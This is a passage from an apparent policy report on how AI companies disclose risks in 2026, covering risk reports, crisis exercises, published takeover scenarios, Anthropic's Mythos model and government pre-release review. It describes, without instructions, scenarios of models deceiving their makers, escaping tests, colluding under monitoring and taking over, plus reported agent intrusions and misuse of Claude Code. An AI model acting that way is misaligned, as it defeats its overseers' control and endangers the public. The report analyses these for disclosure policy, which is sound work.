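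The weakest assumption is that readers leak independently of one another. People at one company hear the same news and react to the same decisions. If each reader has a 0.05% chance of leaking in nine years out of ten, but a bitter dispute raises it to 0.55% in the tenth, the average is still 0.1%. The chance of a leak in a random year falls slightly, to about 15%, but it is just under 10% in a quiet year and about 67% in the year of the dispute. A leak is therefore most likely when the company is under most strain, which may well be when the report contains something worth leaking.

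The calculation also leaves out differences between readers. Most would never leak anything, but a few might do so readily if they thought the public was being misled. The calculation omits theft by intruders, and it counts a leaked sentence the same as a leaked report.

A leak does less harm the more a company has already published. If someone had leaked Anthropic's pilot report, competitors would have learned some training details, but journalists would have found little new. A leaked copy of the August report would give journalists a story, because the public already knows that Anthropic removed an important incident from the published version.

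In return for this risk, Anthropic gets 200 readers who can notice errors. One may have worked on a system the report describes, or may remember an incident that the authors forgot. By the same arithmetic, if each reader had a 1% chance of spotting and reporting a serious error, ten readers would catch it about 10% of the time and 200 readers about 87% of the time. This assumes that readers act independently, which is doubtful here too, since colleagues often share assumptions and may each expect somebody else to speak up.

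A wide readership within the company also makes it harder to mislead the public deliberately. An executive who wanted to remove a passage just because it was embarrassing would know that 200 employees could compare the two versions. Those employees could complain internally or go to a regulator without leaking anything. If only a few senior managers saw the unredacted text, they might all have the same interest in keeping quiet.

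The rule could backfire if authors who worry about 200 readers leave the most sensitive facts out of the "unredacted" report and put them in a separate memo for ten people. They would still satisfy the rule, and nobody comparing the two versions of the report would see the omission. Claude's review is a partial check on this, because the model looked through internal records as well as the draft.

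### Thresholds, interpretations and a voluntary scheme

Between the two general reports, Anthropic rewrote its thresholds for judging its models. The threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons changed from whether AI could "significantly help" people trying to make them to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, those models might have met the earlier threshold.

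Anthropic can defend the change. "Significantly help" is vague enough that a good textbook might qualify, and the new wording comes closer to the real danger because expertise is plausibly what most would-be attackers lack. thezvi accepted this as a reasonable main threat model but worried that it left out other ways AI could help attackers. He was more concerned about the habit of changing a rule as a model approaches it. He now expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He conceded that companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them, but he wanted the reasons for relaxing one to be much stronger than companies now seem to need.

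Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework behind the reports, as "voluntary", and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company publishes a marked-up copy with each version, and the August report has a section on the revisions. Critics can therefore see when a threshold has changed, but they can't prevent it. A chemical plant can't weaken its worst-case scenario in this way, for example by deciding that it involves only half a cylinder of chlorine.

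Anthropic also interprets the rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed one of its own deadlines. Under the policy then in force, if Anthropic used a new model internally in certain ways, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model affected its latest risk report. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April. The critic also thought that giving a few outside customers early access might count as a public release, which would have made the discussion due at once.

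The policy's wording leaves some room for argument about which uses count, and the critic called it a "potential discrepancy". A more basic problem is that no outside body decides whether Anthropic has followed the policy. California's fines apply to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with state law, so missing a deadline in the voluntary policy may have no consequence beyond public criticism.

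Even an honest report is affected by self-assessment, because Anthropic chooses the threats, collects most of the evidence, decides what "low" means and removes what it thinks the public shouldn't see. thezvi assumed the report contained the company's best arguments, found them weaker than he expected, and came away slightly less confident that the risk was low. Yet he was grateful for the report and thought better of Anthropic after reading it. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, but had not expected the company to admit to them all. His praise was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst.

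Bad publicity doesn't seem to have made Anthropic write less so far. The Opus 4.6 report had 53 pages and the August report had more than three times as many, though it also covered more subjects. But the developer that discloses a problem gets the bad publicity. Anthropic said it disclosed the failure on its contractor platforms partly so that other developers would check their own. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. A rival that found the same gap could fix it without telling anyone and avoid a headline about 133 million conversations.

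## Crisis exercises inside AI companies and the scenarios their staff publish

Anthropic's risk reports set out how dangerous it thinks its models are, but not what it would do right after a disaster. On 9 October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had been privately rehearsing their response to one. Staff at some of these companies had already published scenarios under their own names.

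### The "day after" exercises

The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyber attack, that would cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone finding an unanticipated harmful use for a public model. Curi gave a smaller, real example of misuse. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, one hacker used Chinese AI models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it.

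The imagined event resembles the attack on payment services described earlier, but the executives focused mainly on what would follow it. They assumed that the public would turn further against AI and the people who run it, and that Democrats, whom they expected to do well in November's elections, would move fast to shut AI down. (Democrats did win both houses of Congress.) The planners thought shutting AI down would be difficult, because many members of Congress know little about AI, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and people can already download many models capable of harm.

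According to Curi, the planning included "red-teaming" (looking for the worst that could happen) but focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time. They wanted to influence the laws that politicians would pass after the first catastrophe.

OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

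OpenAI's disclaimer was meant to stop people from reading a scenario as a forecast, as newspapers had mistakenly done with Yellowhammer. In this case that reading was partly right, because many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. A company can rehearse an event it considers unlikely, but if its senior staff also expect the event within a year, the public would want to know about both the exercise and the forecast, and be able to tell them apart.

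### Preparing for harm and preparing for blame

The contingency plan described earlier for the payments attack was meant to contain harm. A plan for the political reaction would set out who briefs which senator and what law the company proposes. Curi describes almost entirely political planning, and she reports no measure for stopping a swarm of agents or restoring the water supply.

This doesn't prove the companies have no such measures. Their security teams may well rehearse separately, and OpenAI's statement is broad enough to cover both kinds of exercise. But the companies had an opportunity to mention preparations for containing an attack, and the statements Axios printed don't mention any.

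A senator who had read a plausible scenario beforehand would be better prepared than the officials in RAND's European exercises. But the company teaching the senator would also be regulated by any law that resulted, and a scenario's assumptions can decide which law looks sensible. If the imagined attack comes from a model that anyone can download, lawmakers would naturally want to restrict such models, which would suit companies that sell access to their own. They would more naturally want to inspect a company's internal tests if the attack began there. Lawmakers who receive a proposal based on a private scenario should therefore ask to read the scenario.

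Secrecy also hurt the companies. As with the Bank of England's Project Bookend, the leak revealed the work's existence and purpose but not its findings, and here the purpose was the embarrassing part. The public learned from a headline containing the word "plot" that executives were preparing for a revolt against their own industry. It learned almost nothing that would help anyone prepare for the attack, such as an estimate of how long the power might be off, which a hospital manager could have used.

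### Three published scenarios

In July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, which expanded on a lecture with the same title. He imagined that the arrival of human-level AI had gone very badly and asked how it might have happened. Early that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a longer essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he wanted to "jolt people awake". The most detailed of the three is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by a small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

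| | Barak | Amodei | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of scenario | Misuse; loss of control; a few people taking power; authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand; a "hot mess" of several causes | AI acting on its own; misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects | Loss of control during a race to build better AI |
| Level of detail | One story, a paragraph long, in an otherwise general essay | Causes and examples, but no continuous story | A continuous story about a series of AI models |
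| Does it speak for a company? | No, and it says so | Partly | No |

Barak guesses that if things go badly, the cause will probably be the "hot mess". In the one story he works through, people blame AI for lost jobs and turn against data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, which leaves the best AI available only to the companies themselves and to national security agencies. China starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

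The middle of this story covers the political reaction to an AI-assisted attack, which executives were also rehearsing in private that autumn. Barak discussed it publicly without giving attackers anything useful, so the subject can't be too dangerous to publish. His employer's interests may still have influenced the story, despite his disclaimer. The disaster results from a government restricting new models, and Barak then argues that companies should keep releasing their best models widely, which is how OpenAI makes its money. Readers can allow for this possible bias because they can see the whole chain of events, which they can't do with the scenarios the executives used.

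He also gives a good reason for a company to write several scenarios. A measure that helps in one scenario can do damage in another. Keeping powerful models away from the public may stop a terrorist, but it also leaves those models with a small group of officials and executives, who might abuse them. A company that had written only the terrorist scenario would have no reason to notice that second risk.

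### How much detail Amodei gives

In an essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027, and to advise a head of state on what to worry about. He warns that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

Amodei describes several ways people could lose control of AI, without committing himself to any of them. A model trained on a great deal of science fiction about rebellious machines might imitate them. Or it might decide that it is in a video game whose object is to defeat every other player. Amodei argues that he doesn't need a "specific narrow story" to show that the danger is real. He is right, because refuting any single story would not refute the general concern. But engineers who want to know where a safeguard would fail do need a specific story, and his examples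 aren't detailed enough to build a timeline of events.

He left out details about biological weapons for a different reason. The details could help someone make one. He reports Anthropic's mid-2025 finding that AI models might already be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas, but he doesn't describe the steps involved. This is a reasonable way to decide which parts of a scenario to publish and which to keep for specialists. He did publicise one weakness, citing a study in which most companies that make genetic material to order failed to stop a test order they should have refused. Bostrom might call this an attention hazard. But Amodei used the study to argue for a law requiring such companies to screen their orders, and it is hard to see how he could have made that argument without mentioning the weakness.

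The essay is personal, but Amodei writes "we" when he describes Anthropic's tests and safeguards, and he states the company's view on legislation. He also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, suggesting that they could "brainwash" their customers. He calls this "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to say. Few companies would volunteer such a scenario in an official document, so a signed essay may sometimes be franker than a report that several departments must approve.

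His case for disclosure is mostly about behaviour that companies have already observed. He argues that if one company publishes a worrying behaviour, others can watch for it in their own models, and if every company publishes what it finds, the whole industry understands such behaviour better. Publishing scenarios could help in the same way, although a company can dismiss a rival's imagined event more easily than a rival's test result.

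Amodei mentions cyber attacks only briefly in his essay and expects them to be much less deadly than biological attacks and easier to defend against. Barak gives them more space but also expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic's August risk report left them out. Executives thought a cyber attack was the most likely catastrophe, but none of these three public documents contains a worked scenario of one that disables banks or the power supply.

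### Disagreeing with a story

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company builds a series of models, each of which helps to build the next. Each is more capable than the last and potentially less trustworthy. Agent-4 deceives its makers and ensures that its successor, Agent-5, is even less loyal to them. A whistleblower also leaks an internal memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times.

Barak compares *AI 2027* with another well-known story, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that story, an AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and laboratories. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and its companies and security agencies behave plausibly. But he considers it less likely than he might have a few years ago.

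Barak doubts one step in the scenario, in which Agent-4 pretends to do its job while secretly pursuing its own aim. He argues that current models fail differently. They may cheat at a task or break obvious rules to finish it, but the failure is related to the task. He calls this "bounded misalignment". If he is right, a company can use one model to monitor another without the two colluding. He accepts that more capable models might start to scheme, and that some people think current models already scheme too well for anyone to notice.

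Written scenarios are supposed to let readers criticize specific steps. Because *AI 2027* is a sequence of events, a researcher at a leading developer could identify the step he doubted, and developers know what to look for during training in case he is wrong. It would be much harder to criticize Amodei's examples or a report that rates the risk as "low" in this way.

The most detailed story came from people outside the companies, probably because they could describe an invented developer making terrible decisions without a lawyer asking whether a character was based on a real executive. But they had to guess at things employees know, such as how closely a company monitors its newest model. A developer could combine that freedom with inside knowledge by letting staff write about an invented company and having an outside reviewer check that the story contains no secrets.

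### Written plans for named events

One participant in an online discussion of what Anthropic should do proposed something more practical than an essay. Anthropic should have explicit written plans for particular events, hold drills for them where that makes sense, and publish the plans or at least ask outsiders to comment on them. The proposal gives four examples:

- Anthropic has to pause because of a commitment in its safety framework
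- the company catches a model making a full attempt to escape
- someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it
- a competitor makes credible claims about AI that would give it a decisive advantage

These would be contingency plans as this report uses the term, and at least two of them are about containing harm. An escape is also no longer a remote possibility after OpenAI's incident in July 2026.

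Some of the four plans are easier to publish than others. If Anthropic published its full plan for stolen weights, a thief could learn how the company would discover the theft and how long that might take. If it published its full plan for responding to a model's escape, a model might read it. In both cases the company could publish who makes the decisions, whom it would tell and how soon, and show the technical steps only to outside reviewers. The plan for a pause contains little that would help an attacker, but it could alarm customers and investors. That may be a reason for Anthropic to keep it private, but it is also a good reason for the public to want it. The plan for a competitor's breakthrough is the hardest to publish. If Anthropic wrote that it would speed up, rivals would have another reason to race, and if it wrote that it would slow down, a rival could gain an advantage by exaggerating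 its own progress.

Drills matter more than the proposal's brief mention of them suggests, because they expose problems that a written plan can't, such as that the person assigned to read security alerts at the weekend has changed jobs. Anthropic could publish a report and an action plan after each drill, as Britain's Covid-19 inquiry recommended for government exercises, even if it kept the contingency plan itself private.

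The same participant suggested that Anthropic keep a written list of the assumptions it means to maintain for each model, again with outside comment, and tell at least its own staff when one no longer holds. Such a list might have helped with the intrusions of 2026. If Anthropic had written "no internet access" on it and asked the company that built its test environments to comment, someone might well have corrected the entry. The list would have taken little work. It would also have become evidence in any lawsuit, but a mistaken assumption is less damaging than a warning that managers ignored.

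### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He argued that their safety work was inadequate given the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would go faster if they stopped.

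The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

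Coxon's post had 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and one of the loudest supporters of competing with China on AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that more senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggested two reasons why the latest warning attracted more attention. One is that Americans had since turned against data centres, so the warning reached people who already distrusted the industry. The other is that the warning may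 have set off what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the number of views is not evidence about the danger.

Sharma's and Coxon's warnings came from Anthropic seven months apart, and one drew more than a hundred times as many views as the other. Anthropic could not have predicted the reaction to the second from the reaction to the first, and a company deciding whether to publish a scenario may face the same uncertainty.

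### A probability without a scenario

Hubinger gave a probability and an outcome but didn't explain how that outcome would happen. Chemical plants report what would happen in the worst case, but not how likely it is. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In his essay, he explains how they might, but carefully avoids saying how likely that is.

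Researchers sometimes give a figure such as 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain. Outsiders compare it with the risks they accept elsewhere, and Axios noted that almost nobody would board an aircraft whose maker gave those odds. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described the problem in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He imagined Ford publishing a paper that listed "Car as an adversary" among its long-term issues, then telling a worried questioner that it couldn't rule out its cars deciding to run people over.

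The number itself is less unusual than the reaction implied. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 5% over five:

1 − √0.9 ≈ 5.1%

Hubinger's figure matches the bottom of the range that Britain's National Risk Register gives for a future pandemic. The comparison is rough, because his figure was a personal estimate, extinction would be far worse than a pandemic, and the danger would probably grow as AI improves. But officials publish the pandemic figure without causing panic, and they describe what would happen and what responders would need. Hubinger's readers were given the figure and told that there was no plan.

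Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expressed a similar fear. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. His version is more useful because readers can ask whether that condition holds and what the company is doing about it.

### Informed, frightened or sold to

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from around the start of June, before the alarm. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

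Three weeks after Coxon's post, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In 2023, YouGov had found 46% concerned that AI would end the human race. Comparing the two figures doesn't measure the effect of Coxon's post, because the questions differ and AI agents had broken into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Quinnipiac also found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

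People were frightened, but they do not seem to have panicked. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it.

There is less sign that people had absorbed the researchers' message. Coxon and Hubinger were worried mainly about AI that escapes human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The public may be right about which danger is more pressing, and the executives preparing for a cyber attack took misuse seriously too. But Hubinger made clear in his post how worried he was and explained very little about why.

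Opinion has also begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Amodei had warned that sensational talk about the danger would make it a partisan issue and lead to deadlock. The poll fits his prediction, though it can't show that sensational talk caused the divide. The reaction in Congress that month also came from both parties.

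Axios also reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. It named no one who held either view. The marketing theory fits the evidence poorly. Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing to sell. Hubinger could have made Anthropic's technology sound powerful without admitting that the company had no plan for controlling it, an admission unlikely to attract investors. Yet a company that warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to build the next model will always face this suspicion. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

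That distrust is an argument for publishing the plans, provided that someone outside the company checks them. A plan for a model's escape would not have addressed Hubinger's admission, because catching one model is a much smaller problem than aligning superintelligence. It would still have given worried readers more than a percentage to examine, such as who can shut the model down and when the company last practised doing so. It might also have caused alarm if newspapers had found it at the wrong moment. But 86% of Americans in the same poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and an outside body could start checking by watching a drill.

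## Telling the government before the public

When an AI company thinks a warning is too dangerous to publish, it can tell officials first. They may be able to help hospitals and banks prepare before attackers hear about it. But officials then have a say in how much everyone else learns, and they may have their own reasons for keeping quiet. American developers took several warnings to the government in 2026, mostly about cyber attacks.

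### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos

By March 2026 Anthropic had trained Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Axios reported on 29 March that the company was privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyber attacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that these warnings had begun at least a month earlier, so officials probably knew about the model two weeks or more before the public did.

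The public found out about Mythos by accident. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, because its publishing software made new files public unless somebody changed the setting. One file was a draft announcement of Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the draft's claim that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In the draft, Anthropic also warned that more such models were coming and that they could outpace defenders. Fortune told Anthropic about the open data store on 26 March and published its article that evening, after Anthropic had closed the store.

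The leak probably did little harm, because the passages Fortune quoted contain a threat model but no flaw that an attacker could use. They refer to an "impending wave" of AI-driven attacks but give no date, whereas officials had heard a warning about 2026.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave it to more than 40 organisations to find and repair flaws in their own code and in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Eleven companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

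Anthropic said it had briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the main US civilian agency for cyber defence. It wouldn't say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in a dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks later CISA still had no access to Mythos, although other agencies were using it. CISA, which helps to protect banks and power plants, had heard what Anthropic thought the model could do, but it couldn't test that or use the model to look for flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that staff of the House Homeland Security Committee received one of the first congressional briefings only in late April, a month after newspaper readers had learned about Mythos.

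The public announcement gave a hospital's computer manager a reason to speed up software updates and a rough deadline. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months. The manager still couldn't find out which of the hospital's programs had flaws.

Some security experts wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, so that all defenders could use it. This would have helped small organisations that Anthropic hadn't chosen, but attackers would have received the tool on the same day. Giving defenders a head start of a few months was the better choice. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors", a criticism that applies whichever choice was right.

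### Report, repair, publish

Anthropic was adapting a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch, a small update that repairs it. The researcher keeps the details secret until an agreed date, often about 90 days after the report. Once users have had time to install the patch, the researcher publishes the details so others can check the work and look for similar mistakes.

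The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem, because the researcher may publish once it passes, even if there is no patch. Secrecy is easy to justify for a few months, while the flaw is unfixed and publication would mostly help attackers. Even when the practice works, attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixed, so anyone who updates slowly is exposed.

Fortune followed a quick version of this practice when it told Anthropic about the company's open data store and waited to publish its article until Anthropic had closed the store.

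Mythos strained the practice because it found so many flaws. Graham said it could find "tens of thousands". Somebody who understands the affected program has to confirm each flaw and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. In a June executive order, President Trump told several agencies to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. The order also changed how the government would examine new models.

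### The unpublished testing framework

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

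Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable. Later in June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument is persuasive, because a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market will find a request hard to refuse.

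The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Only participating companies would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* had already objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so people who know the models best might be unable to read the rules for testing them.

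After officials met the companies, Coleman (2026) reported in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the framework would exclude models that anyone can download, and that officials encouraged companies to share other models as close to public release as possible. Even from these few details, outsiders could point out that criminals can use downloadable models too, and that the AI agents that broke out that summer did so during testing and development. A government that first sees a model shortly before its release may have missed the period in which people could lose control of it.

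Members of Congress complained about the process and the secrecy. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said in July that there was "far too much confusion", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). In August lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026), and several senators wrote to ask for information.

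Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. The government soon released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, warned that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found that answered a narrower request. This came despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)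 describes:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, confidential advice |
| Draft of the executive order, 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, commercial secrets |

Part of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which cyber skills worry American officials most. There seems to be less reason to hide what companies agree to do, how long a review lasts or whether a developer can challenge a decision. The rules for chemical plants handle secrecy better, because they restrict only the most sensitive results to reading rooms.

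Whether to publish the partner list is harder to decide, because thieves would learn which companies have early copies of a powerful model. Yet Anthropic had named its eleven Glasswing partners in April. The Center for American Progress worries that if the list is secret, an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public cannot rule it out.

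A writer at Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that the government had little to hide because it had not yet developed a proper method for judging these models. The framework is only seven pages long, which is consistent with that. If he is right, officials could publish most of it without revealing much.

Giving secrets to the government also gives attackers another place to steal them from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

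### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

In July Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that Mythos helped find. One removed much of the protection of HAWK, a new digital signature system, and the other worked against a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. Publishing the attacks also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the company could send people its code for the HAWK attack so they could see whether it recovered secret keys, though the AES result was harder to verify.

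Later discoveries did affect cryptography in use, and the companies took them to the government first. The public first learned of them from two official notices on 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true if the danger was serious but some way off, though neither notice made this clear. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

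Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

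Officials issued their own reassurance the same day, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026) that "the world is not ending." The security press had largely accepted the reassurance by the next day. Johnson (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026) thought the statement strongly suggested that no cryptographic apocalypse was close.

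The public statement offered a remedy without describing the flaw. NIST has already published "post-quantum" standards, meant to resist future quantum computers, and the companies said these use different mathematics that the weaknesses don't affect. A bank's engineers can therefore start replacing their cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it. The statement is thus much more useful than most warnings that leave out the dangerous part.

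The statement is less useful for deciding what to replace first. An engineer with 500 systems to update would want to know which ones use an affected algorithm. Bitcoin owners are worse off, because they prove ownership with signatures based on elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics, and the statement doesn't specify whether those signatures are affected. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 on 5 December, but had lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

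The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they did not say when they had found them, so nobody can check this. An exact date would be little help to an attacker, though the companies may worry that rivals could use it to work out how fast their models are improving.

Even a vague announcement creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because other researchers learn there is something to find. The companies replied that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a good argument for doing the research but doesn't settle how much to announce. The better defence of the announcement is that thousands of organisations have to replace their cryptography and would not hurry without a reason.

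Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer. The two companies gave no date for publishing their methods. Replacing cryptography can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied, so publishing an attack could do damage even after everyone has switched.

### Scenarios that have no patch

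Coordinated disclosure would work well for part of the attack on payment services described earlier. If the agent had used a flaw in the payment firm's software, the firm could fix the flaw and publish an account of it a few months later. The banks' shared dependence on that firm might take years to change, but a regulator could set a deadline and check progress.

There may be no fix for a scenario in which a model deceives its developer and copies itself to other computers. Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A company that waited for such a plan before publishing its scenario might never publish it.

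People who find software flaws usually don't work for the company that has to fix them, so they can threaten to publish if it delays. An AI developer that writes a loss-of-control scenario about its own model has to both find the danger and fix it, with no outside finder to hold it to a deadline. The government could do so, but officials who have agreed with the company on what to disclose and when will find it hard to press for more.

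Reporting only to the government also excludes people who could help. When software has a flaw, usually only its maker can patch it, so telling the maker may be enough. But preparing for a loss of control would involve rival developers, data centres, water companies and independent researchers, most of whom would not see the report.

Some of the weaknesses described in such a scenario can be fixed. If a developer finds that a supposedly isolated test environment is connected to the internet, it can close the connection and then publish what happened, as Anthropic did after the intrusions of 2026. Details of how the company monitors its models may have to stay private while it still uses those methods. For other passages, the company could set a review date, for example by agreeing to publish after a year unless an independent reader found the text still dangerous. No such date is publicly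 known for Britain's departmental register of AI risks.

### Regular interviews with developers

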